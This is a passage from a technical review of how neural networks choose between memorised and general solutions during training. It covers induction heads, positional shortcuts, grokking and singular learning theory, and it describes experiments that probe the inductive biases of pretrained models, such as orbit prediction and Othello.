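The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered memorised its training pairs before it learned a general method. Both methods fitted the training data, so the data alone cannot explain why memorisation came first or why the general method replaced it. The same question arises whenever a lookup table or a shortcut based on position does as well in training as a general algorithm. Researchers study it using small tasks with known candidate solutions, and track each one during training.

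### The induction circuit

Much of this work concerns the induction circuit, a general method of copying that competes with memorised knowledge of which token usually follows which. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks the circuit through the training of 34 Transformers. In this circuit, one head records which token preceded each position. A later head finds a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

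The later head uses the earlier head's output, so the two must be in different layers, and one-layer models do not develop the circuit. The method works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Models with more than one layer gained most of this ability in a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to the same time. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, so other mechanisms may contribute there.

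Whether the circuit forms depends on the data. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained identical models on two artificial corpora with similar token statistics. In one corpus, the last few tokens determined the probabilities of the next token. In the other, a grammar generated documents made of nested segments, sentences and phrases. Induction heads never formed on the first corpus but appeared after about 6,000 steps on the second, much as they did in a language model trained on real text.

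Rohweder and colleagues attribute induction heads to the hierarchy. However, induction cannot improve predictions on the first corpus, because a table of fixed probabilities already predicts it as well as possible. Induction heads also form on flat strings with no grammar, so hierarchy cannot be necessary, though it may be one reason they help predict ordinary text.

### A positional shortcut

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) used flat strings of this kind. Each training string has ℓ random tokens, a trigger token, the answer, another ℓ random tokens, and the trigger again. The model must repeat the answer after the second trigger. With ℓ = 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. In general, if the second trigger is at position T, the answer is at (T + 1)/2. A head can therefore find the answer from position alone, whereas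 an induction head finds it by looking for the earlier trigger.

Both methods are perfect in training. But if a test string has one random token before the first trigger and five after the answer, the answer moves to position 3 while the second trigger stays at position 9. The shortcut then returns the random token at position 5 instead of the answer.

Kawata and colleagues analysed a one-layer model whose input at each position already includes the previous token, which takes the place of the circuit's first step. After one large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices, its attention contains both methods. If a share q_ℓ of the training strings has gap ℓ, these strings strengthen each method by about q_ℓ/ℓ. The positional links differ between gaps (position 9 to 5, 11 to 6 and so on), so each link draws strength only from its own strings. The rule "attend to the token after the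 trigger" is the same for every gap, so its contributions add up. The strength of the strongest positional link relative to the induction rule is therefore

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ),

which Kawata and colleagues call the max-sum ratio.

| Gaps in the training strings | R |
|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1 |
| 3 to 8, equally often | 0.27 |
| 13 to 18, equally often | 0.20 |

The last two rows have equally many gaps, but longer gaps give a lower ratio because the values of 1/ℓ are closer together.

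With several possible triggers, the induction signal divides among them but the positional signal does not, so the model needs a lower R to learn induction. Kawata and colleagues prove that the model answers every test string correctly when R is below one threshold and fails on some when R is above another. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of triggers. The paper also derives the mix of string lengths that needs the least compute while keeping R at or below 1 divided by the number of triggers. With four triggers, this mix has gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in proportions of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, which makes every q_ℓ/ℓ equal and R exactly 1/4.

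In experiments, a wider range of gaps led to better answers on the test strings, and fewer of the errors came from the position that the shortcut predicts. A three-layer Transformer with MLPs, trained in the usual way, showed the same trend, with a less sharp switch than the simplified model. Varied syntax also pushed networks towards general rules in the experiments on English questions, but in the study of gaps the researchers could calculate why variety had this effect.

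### Memorised pairs and rival circuits

Most text contains some pairs that a model can usefully memorise, such as "Alan" followed by "Turing". In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied how such pairs affect the growth of the induction circuit. They prove that, for a family of copying tasks, training can stay within a small set of coordinates, each with a simple meaning. A two-layer Transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs has 28 such coordinates. In practice, learning was concentrated in four. Three correspond to the steps of the induction circuit, and the fourth to recalling a token's usual partner from memory.

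The memory coordinate grew first and had almost levelled off before the other three moved much. By then the network answered the familiar pairs correctly, so those examples produced almost no gradient for the induction circuit. Let f_r be the share of rare tokens, which have no partner to memorise, and f_v the share of cases in which a common token has an unusual partner. Memorisation multiplies the circuit's gradient by about

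f_r + (1 − f_r) × f_v.

If 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens have an unusual partner 20% of the time, the gradient falls to 28% of its former size, and the circuit forms later. If the relevant pair occurs b times in a long context, the gradient is about b times as large, and the circuit forms earlier.

When Musat and colleagues allowed only the four coordinates to change, learning closely resembled that of the full network. The proof covers only networks that start within the 28 coordinates. Randomly initialised networks start outside them but moved towards them in experiments. The proof also assumes that tokens are interchangeable and that some attention weights stay fixed.

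In a three-layer network, the two heads of the circuit can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. All three versions solve the task, so neither the data nor the accuracy favours any one of them. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and found that different versions formed in different regions of starting values, some with very sharp boundaries.

The circuit whose weights start largest is not always the one that forms. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large starting weight both in itself and in the competing circuit in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 suppresses the one in layers 1 and 3, which would otherwise have formed. Such interactions make the outcome hard to predict from the starting weights, even with only a few coordinates.

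### Fit against complexity

During training, a model can also switch from a general method to a memorised one. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on sequences of balls, each drawn from one of D urns. The model had to predict each ball from the earlier ones. It could memorise the contents of all D urns and work out which urn the sequence came from, or estimate the urn's proportions from the balls drawn so far.

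Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 20%, and a new urn produces a long sequence that is half red. The memorising method ends up giving red a probability of 20%, because the 20% urn is more likely than the 90% urn to produce an even split. The general method gives about 50%. On sequences from the training urns, however, memorising is more accurate, because identifying one of two urns takes fewer draws than estimating an unknown proportion.

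Wurgaft and colleagues model the network as a Bayesian learner with a preference for simple methods. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is how much lower the memorising method's average loss is than the general method's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general methods, measured by the compressed size of their code and data. The loss term grows with training while the complexity term stays fixed, so the general method can be ahead at first and then fall behind the memorising method.

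With few urns, memorising wins almost immediately. More urns make the memorised list longer and its advantage in accuracy smaller, so the switch comes later. If C stands for the whole complexity term, the two methods draw level at

N* = [C/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, for example, doubling the quantity in brackets would quadruple the time to the switch. The measured times grew faster than the number of urns, though the last two deviated from the prediction.

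The team fitted γ, α and β to checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including under conditions left out of the fit. On many versions of a linear regression task, it explained an average of 97% of the variation. On a classification task, its mean agreement with the networks was 0.92. Transformers with wider MLPs had a lower β and memorised more, so the strength of this simplicity bias varies between Transformers.

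The team estimated β from trained networks, so the formula does not explain where the preference for simplicity comes from. It also assumes that a method's compressed size reflects how hard it is for a Transformer to implement. Wurgaft and colleagues call this assumption a crucial limitation.

### Grokking on questions that combine two facts

In grokking, a network learns the general solution only after it has fitted the training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using questions that combine two facts. For example, given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a network should be able to tell when Barack's wife was born without writing down any steps. They trained an eight-layer Transformer on 40,000 artificial facts and many combinations of them. It fitted the training data after about 14,000 training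 steps, and until then its accuracy on new combinations never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many training steps.

After grokking, the lower layers found the intermediate answer (Michelle) and the upper layers looked up her year of birth. The intermediate answer was already present when grokking began, but it had little effect on the prediction. Activation patching showed that this effect grew as accuracy improved.

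Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution has to store. The training set had 7.2 combinations for each of the 38,000 facts used in combinations, so a lookup table must hold about 314,000 items, including the 40,000 individual facts. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, favours the circuit because it stores less.

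This account fits several results. A higher ratio of combinations to facts sped up generalization, while a larger dataset with the same ratio did not. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data, so generalization was barely delayed. Stronger weight decay also sped up grokking.

The need for two copies also explains why the network could not combine the other 2,000 facts, even after 2 million steps. Those facts appeared in training only on their own, so nothing led the network to store them in the upper layers, where the second lookup takes place. On a task that compared two entities, such as which of two people is older, the network looked up both facts in the same layers, and it did generalize to facts it had seen only on their own.

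He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, used Transformers that share parameters between layers, so one stored copy of a fact can serve both lookups. These networks learned to combine facts that appeared in training only on their own, and the process stabilised after a million training steps. When the training data also included combinations with each of these facts in both positions, the same two-step path formed within 300,000 training steps.

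When the added combinations used these facts only in the second position, accuracy still jumped late, but the correct intermediate answer did not appear in the middle layers. A late jump therefore does not prove that a network has learned the intended algorithm. After fine-tuning on 2,000 new facts, even the networks with the two-step path could use a new fact for the first lookup but not for the second, unless they trained much longer or on more combinations.

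### Changing the speed of grokking

In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) returned to addition modulo 113 and varied the training setup. Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay both made one-layer Transformers generalise sooner. The effect of layer normalisation depended on its position.

| Inputs normalised | When the network generalized |
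|---|---|
| MLP | earliest |
| MLP and attention | second to MLP alone |
| Attention values only | much sooner than with no normalisation |
| Attention queries, keys and values | slightly sooner than with no normalisation |
| Attention queries and keys only | not within 10,000 passes through the data |

Singh and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortcut in the MLP, which can use the length of its input vectors, as well as their direction, to memorise examples. When they set all the vectors to the same length in a network that had memorised its data, the training loss rose sharply. This increase shrank as the network began to generalise. Normalising the MLP's input removes the shortcut. Normalising only queries and keys made attention more concentrated, which may have made it harder for the network to combine the two numbers.

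The fastest and slowest of the four main designs ended up representing numbers with vectors made of a few waves, as in the modular addition algorithms described earlier. In these cases, normalisation affected when the general solution formed but not its basic type.

The experiments also weaken another explanation of grokking. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues attributed it to a transition from lazy learning, in which a network fits its data while its internal features barely change, to rich learning, in which it develops new features. They controlled how lazy the learning was by multiplying the network's output by a constant c and dividing the learning rate by c², which keeps the steps comparable under SGD with squared error.

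Singh and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size. The constant then roughly cancels:

step ≈ −η × cm/√(c²v) = −η × m/√v,

where η is the learning rate, and m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. Dividing η by c² therefore makes the steps unequal. With c = 10, the learning rate falls by a factor of 100, and so does the effective weight decay, because standard software multiplies the two. Either change delays generalization by itself. When the team kept the learning rate fixed, a larger c made networks generalize sooner, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Internal features also changed throughout training. These results count against the lazy-to-rich account for Transformers trained this way on modular addition, but not for SGD with squared error, where the correction is valid.

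### Singular learning theory

Memorisation came first in grokking and last with the urns. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a general way to compare such solutions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, set out its central formula. After n training samples, the region of parameter space around a solution has a free energy of approximately

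n·L + λ·log n.

L is the solution's average loss, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The region with lower free energy has higher posterior probability.

The coefficient λ describes how precisely the parameters must be set. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so a broad, flat region has a low λ. With n samples, the posterior concentrates on settings whose excess loss is at most about 1/n. These settings occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), and each has a weight of about e^(−nL). Multiplying the volume by the weight and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

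Suppose a complex solution has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 50, while a simpler one has a loss of 0.012 and a λ of 20. The two are equally favoured when 0.002 × n = 30 × log n, which happens at about 182,000 samples.

| Samples | Free energy, complex solution | Free energy, simple solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 304 |
| 182,000 | 2,426 | 2,426 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,276 |

The posterior puts more weight on the simpler solution up to that point and on the more accurate one afterwards. The change is abrupt. If the smaller terms the formula omits cancel, 3% more samples move the odds from even to about 22,000 to 1. If both solutions had the same loss, the simpler one would always have more weight.

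In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in ordinary training. They trained networks to infer a linear rule from noisy examples in the prompt, with training rules drawn from pools of different sizes. For pools of intermediate size, the networks first approached ridge regression, a general method that estimates any linear rule from the examples. They later moved towards a method that relies on the memorised pool and is more accurate on the training rules. The estimated λ was lower for ridge regression, as the theory requires.

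### Which solutions training can reach

An important objection is that free energy describes Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings at once. Gradient descent moves from one setting to a nearby one, so it also matters whether the intermediate stages of a solution are learnable. Evolution produced eyes and not cameras, plausibly because a crude eye is useful and half a camera is not, however complex the finished designs are. Similarly, Transformers learn PARITY far more easily when training includes the intermediate answers.

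Several of the experiments above support the objection. In the two-layer networks of Musat and colleagues, induction can answer every training example, and its rule takes less space to write down than a long list of partners. Fit and compressed size both favour induction, yet the networks memorised the list first, because memorisation needed only one coordinate to grow, while the induction circuit needed three to work together. Grokking raises the same problem. If the general solution fits the training data as well as the lookup table and is simpler, a Bayesian learner should prefer it from the start, so the early memorisation must come from the path training takes.

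Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that gradient descent does not always find the most probable parameters. They reply that the theory has still been useful in practice, because the networks of Carroll and colleagues changed with more training steps much as the posterior changes with more samples. Another reply is to apply the volume argument to each intermediate stage of training and ask how much of the space within reach of the current weights contains the next useful component. This would bring the path of training into the theory, but researchers would need to know the components in advance, and for most of what a language model learns, beyond examples such as the induction circuit, they don't.

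## Testing how pretrained models extrapolate

Most of the experiments so far trained small networks from scratch, often with dozens of seeds. Large pretrained models cost too much to train that many times. Their biases also come from both architecture and pretraining, so a test of the finished model measures the combined effect, and separating the two takes further experiments.

Researchers treat the pretrained model as a learner by giving it examples that fit several rules and observing how it answers on new inputs. They can put the examples in a prompt, which leaves the weights fixed, so the answers show which rules the model already applies readily. They can also fine-tune the model on the examples to see which rules it reaches with a little more training. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same task.

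### Retrieving the token to the left or the right

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether the limits that C-RASP predicts for small Transformers survive large-scale pretraining. In their retrieval tasks, the model reads a string and then a query token from that string, and must return one of the query's neighbours. For the string "k 4 m 7 p m 2" and the query m, the possible answers are:

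| Occurrence of m | Left neighbour | Right neighbour | C-RASP program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 7 | yes |
| Last | p | 2 | no |

Finding the last occurrence is a version of the flip-flop problem. If the query occurs only once, programs exist for finding either neighbour. The team also tested copying, which has a program only if no token repeats. All these predictions are the same in both directions. For instance, the program for a unique query records which pairs of tokens occur side by side, which identifies the left neighbour as easily as the right one.

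The team prompted Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) with strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. In every matched pair of tasks, the models were better at retrieving the right neighbour than the left one, and better at copying forwards than backwards. This held for every model, prompt template and length. It also held when the prompt contained only solved examples, so the words "left" and "right" cannot explain it. The gap was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

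Other results departed from the C-RASP pattern. The models copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly but were poor at finding the neighbours of a token's first occurrence. The theory concerns inputs longer than those in training, and pretraining texts are far longer than 50 tokens, so the copying result does not contradict it. The poor retrieval shows that an ability can be hard to elicit from a pretrained model even when the task suits the architecture.

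The difference between left and right can be traced to attention heads inside the models. Forward copying relies on induction heads. Backward copying relies on what Veitsman and colleagues call anti-induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token before it. These heads were weaker in the pretrained models. Ablating the induction heads made forward copying collapse but hardly changed backward copying, and ablating the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. The team suggests that ordinary text trains induction more, but they did not analyse the pretraining data to check.

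### What fine-tuning removed

To separate the effects of pretraining from those of the architecture, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. The difference between left and right largely disappeared, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. On the longer inputs, accuracy stayed at 100% for the six tasks with C-RASP programs but dropped for the four without them.

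The preference for the right neighbour therefore came from pretraining, and modest further training could remove it. The failures on longer inputs matched those of small Transformers trained from scratch, which suggests that the architecture caused them. But the team fine-tuned only this one model, an older design with absolute positional encodings, and counted only the runs whose training loss converged to zero.

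The evidence for the larger models comes from asking them to copy paragraphs of mock Latin. The team generated paragraphs of about 500 tokens with many repeated words and sentences. With the same prompts, the models had copied passages of similar length from recent research papers without error, but they made mistakes on the mock Latin. Almost every mistake began at an ambiguous token, one followed by different tokens at different places in the paragraph. In one case, the passage ended with "magnam" and a full stop, but "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier. The model wrote "velit" instead of the full stop and continued with words that did not belong there.

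Induction heads should fail in just this way when tokens repeat, but part of the pattern could be chance, because ambiguous tokens are common. About 45% of the distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous for Llama, and they make up an even larger share of the text because each occurs at least twice.

The bias also affected a practical task. Llama models could list the entries in a software project's history in their original order almost perfectly, but they did worse at reversing the list, which programmers must do when they reapply changes to another version.

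### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test, called an inductive bias probe, for tasks that have many acceptable answers, unlike retrieval tasks, which have one. It measures whether a model extrapolates as if its inputs had a particular hidden state, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game.

Their simplest example is a marker on a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. "Right" and "right, right, left" are different inputs, but both leave the marker at position 2. A model that has learned to think of these sequences as movements along a line should treat the two alike when it learns something new about them. The probe works as follows:

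1. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and draw 100 sequences with the labels of their states.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on these 100 examples.
3. They record its predictions on a fixed set of other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 datasets and measure how often the predictions for two sequences agree.

Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m the function that the model learns from one dataset. The two scores are

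R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)],

where the probabilities cover all the datasets and pairs of sequences. R-IB is high if the model respects states by giving sequences in the same state the same answer. D-IB is high if it distinguishes between states. Both are necessary, because a model that always answers 0 respects every state but distinguishes none. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

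They applied the probe to this line and to the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces after a sequence of moves. They pretrained each network to predict the next move and compared it with a network fine-tuned from random weights.

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
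| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained Transformer's top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and 99.9% of the time in Othello. Its probe scores were much weaker. On the line, it scored lower than the LSTM and the other recurrent-style networks in the study. In Othello, pretraining left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

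Vafa and colleagues found a partial explanation in the training objective. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and a model that only has to predict legal moves can ignore the difference between them. The pretrained Transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. All the other networks showed the same tendency. The networks' biases therefore lean towards the information needed to predict the next token, which is less than the full state.

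A pretrained model can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board. In a separate experiment, networks learned to identify which colour had more pieces. The pretrained Transformer reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the randomly initialised one, even though the randomly initialised one scored better on the probe. Vafa and colleagues report that probe scores correlate with performance on such tasks across networks, but this pair is an exception. The Othello probe also covered only a narrow set of positions, all from the first ten moves of games that used the same squares in different orders.

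### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on planets' coordinates, recorded at regular intervals in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems (R² > 0.9999). In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies.

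States and outputs are now continuous, so exact agreement is no longer a useful measure. The probe instead compares how close the predictions for two inputs are across datasets:

I(x, x′) = −average of (m(x) − m(x′))².

The researchers calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model given the true state as input. If the Transformer extrapolates from the Newtonian state, its values should match the oracle's. They did not match after the Transformer was fine-tuned on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state. The Transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

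The team then fine-tuned the Transformer to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from an oracle's predictions every time.

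The comparison favours the oracle, because it receives the masses while the Transformer has to infer them. A small planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so it is almost impossible to infer from the planet's positions. The team partly dealt with this by labelling two points on every test orbit in the force experiment. They also ran a version with two bodies of similar mass, and the results were still poor. This model therefore does fail, but the cause could be the architecture, the training objective or the way the data represent space.

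### Changing the biases to get a force law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that part of the problem was how space was represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Each token starts with a random vector, so nothing in the initial vectors shows which bins are close together. A linear probe of the trained network's token vectors recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Points on a circular orbit blurred into four clouds, which makes it hard to calculate distance and therefore force.

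Liu and colleagues trained small Transformers on simpler orbits and added three biases:

- **Smoothness.** The network received coordinates as continuous numbers, so nearby points had similar inputs from the start.
- **Stability.** The team added random noise to earlier positions during training. Without it, small errors accumulated as the network extended an orbit, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away.
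- **Locality in time.** The network could see only the last two positions.

The last change follows from the physics. If r_i is the planet's position at step i and Δt is the time between steps, Newton's law gives approximately

r_{i+1} = 2r_i − r_{i−1} − Δt² × GM × r_i/|r_i|³,

where GM is the strength of the sun's gravity. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one.

With smoothness and stability but a context of 100 positions, the networks predicted orbits well, but linear probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit more accurately (R² of about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). With a context of two positions, R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the dimensions of the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the model with the longer context Keplerian and the one with the shorter context Newtonian, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses and Newton explained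 them by forces.

The Keplerian networks predicted future positions more accurately because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. Fitting ellipses therefore helps a Transformer that can see a long history, and Vafa and colleagues' model may have failed to learn Newton's law partly because prediction did not require it. The Transformer learned the force-like solution when a short context made curve fitting nearly impossible, so this result doesn't show which solution it would favor if both were available.

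Two further differences limit what the follow-up shows about the original result. Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 in every orbit, whereas the star's mass varied in the original data and cannot be inferred from two positions, because measuring an acceleration takes at least three. They also relied on linear probes and did not run the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether their Newtonian networks would use force when learning a new task.

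### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A version of the ambiguous-data experiment can be run with prompts alone, without the access to a model's weights that fine-tuning requires. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 using prompts with 16 labelled examples. In one experiment, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The model's labels for positive restaurant reviews then showed whether it had followed sentiment or topic.

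Both versions strongly favoured sentiment over topic, length and the presence of particular words. When the task was to compare two texts, the base version tended to rely on superficial features, such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions used the texts' meaning. Instruction training may have included similar tasks, so this preference could come from training on those tasks rather than from a general bias towards meaning.

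Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models. On average, the instruction-trained version followed the less obvious feature 31% of the time. Replacing some examples with unambiguous ones raised this to 52%, and adding an explanation to each ambiguous example instead raised it to 64%. Some biases persisted. The model continued to label reviews by sentiment when instructed to use punctuation and, in a separate test, when some examples fitted only punctuation.

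Newer models' accuracy also depends on how informative their examples are. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with ones that identify the rule, using models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Examples that identified the rule gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and their advantage generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested whether models propose simple explanations for a set of observations. Worked examples as complex as the test problem improved the explanations for harder problems, but simpler examples did not significantly improve them.

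A model can also infer the intended rule but fail to follow it. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) gave vision-language models five solved examples showing which of two conflicting cues to use, such as the object on the left or the one on the right. The examples hardly changed the models' choices. When asked to state the rule, the models often named the correct one for left and right but rarely followed it. With some other cues, they failed to perceive the relevant object or to work out any specific rule. All these failures can produce the same wrong answer, so researchers cannot tell from answers alone whether a bias affects perception, inference or action.

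### Recovering a prior by repeated prompting

Experiments with ambiguous examples compare two rules at a time. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried to recover a whole prior from GPT-4, with a method that psychologists use on people. They told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, for example, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again in a new prompt. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each.

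Suppose the model answers by drawing a hypothesis h from its posterior P(h | d), where d is the data in the prompt, and the researchers then draw new data from P(d | h). Alternating these two steps is Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical procedure. After enough rounds, the starting data no longer influences the answers, and they follow the prior P(h).

In the coin task, the model predicted the number of heads in 100 more tosses from the number in the first 10. The chains drifted towards 0% and 100% heads, which suggested that the model's prior favored extremely biased coins. Experiments on people had produced a similar pattern.

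Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model with no prior could produce this result. Suppose the model repeats the proportion in its prompt, so that 7 heads in 10 become a prediction of 70 in 100. The next 10 simulated tosses might give 8 heads, and the 10 after that might give 6. Eventually a round gives 0 or 10 heads, and the chain stays there. The average number of heads across chains does not change from round to round, so the share of chains that end at 10 heads equals the starting proportion. A chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 has a 30% chance of ending at 10.

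A true prior should not depend on the starting value, so one check is to compare the results from different starting values. GPT-4o mini failed this check, and its results followed the formula for pure repetition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each converged on a stable distribution from every starting value, and neither distribution was concentrated at the extremes. All the models passed on lifespans. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so the original coin result could still reflect a real prior, but it is no longer good evidence for one.

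*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris et al., 2026) tested Qwen-3 models on random functions drawn from Gaussian processes, which are priors over continuous functions. A setting called the kernel determines how smooth the functions tend to be. The models received up to 49 input-output pairs from a function and predicted the output at a new input. Their errors came close to those of a Gaussian process that used the correct kernel.

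The team then calculated which kernel made the models' predictions most probable. Rough kernels did, even when the true functions were smooth. But a rough kernel allows outputs to vary more, so it also assigns more probability to many predictions that a smooth kernel would rule out. When the team applied the same test to predictions from a Gaussian process known to have a smooth kernel, it also appeared to be biased toward rough functions, which revealed an error that the language models' results alone would have hidden. Correcting for this error removed the models' apparent bias toward roughness in some cases, though they still seemed biased toward functions whose outputs change over short distances.

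### When the test itself decides the answer

Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness to prompting, because it changes the biases it is supposed to measure. When Akata and colleagues fine-tuned their models on smooth functions, the models' predictions shifted towards smooth kernels. The amount of fine-tuning data also affects results on the inductive bias probe. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered the pretrained Transformer's R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. The scores therefore depend on the fine-tuning procedure as well as the model.

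A test can also be impossible to pass. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) studied a bias that helps children learn words. Children who learn that balls are round and blocks are square come to expect shape to define other kinds of object too. Cacioli trained small Transformers from scratch on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which each noun always appeared with the same invented shape word, while the colour and texture words varied. Across 120 runs, the models always chose the right shape for nouns they had seen, but scored 50% to 52% on new nouns, where guessing gives 50%.

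The main test asked which of two shapes went with a noun that the model had never encountered. Even a learner that knew shape was the defining feature would have to guess, so the result does not show a failure to generalise. A fairer test first gives one example of the new noun. Cacioli also ran this test, and the example made the correct shape word more likely. But it helped almost as much when the question was about a different new noun, so the models were repeating a recent word rather than linking a shape to a noun.

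Even that result is inconclusive. The models may have failed to connect the example with the right noun because they could hardly tell the new nouns apart, regardless of what they had learned about shape. The new nouns' vectors had never been trained, and they all produced almost identical activity inside the network. When Cacioli replaced these vectors with those of familiar nouns, the differences in activity returned.

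## From a circuit in one network to a general tendency

A circuit describes one trained network, whereas an inductive bias is a tendency of a whole training setup. Arguing from a circuit to a bias takes four inferences:

- from the circuit to the whole behaviour it should explain
- from this network to others that differ only in their seeds
- from small models to large ones
- from what the networks learned to why training favoured it over the alternatives

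The universality hypothesis, which Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020, holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same or similar features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activity. If the hypothesis is true, a circuit found in one network should also appear in others trained from different random seeds, and perhaps in networks of different sizes. We would still not know how much of a behaviour the circuit explains or why training produces that circuit. Whether the hypothesis is true also depends on how closely two circuits must match to count as similar. For example, networks that add modulo p share a general method, but some resemble the clock algorithm and others the pizza algorithm.

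### From a circuit to the whole behaviour

To find a circuit, researchers usually choose prompts that represent a task, score each connection in the network by its average effect on those prompts, and keep the connections with the highest scores. This procedure returns a single circuit even if the network handles different prompts in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether that happens. They scored each circuit by

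faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline),

where each term is the strength of the preference for the correct answer, and the baseline is the model with the whole circuit ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model.

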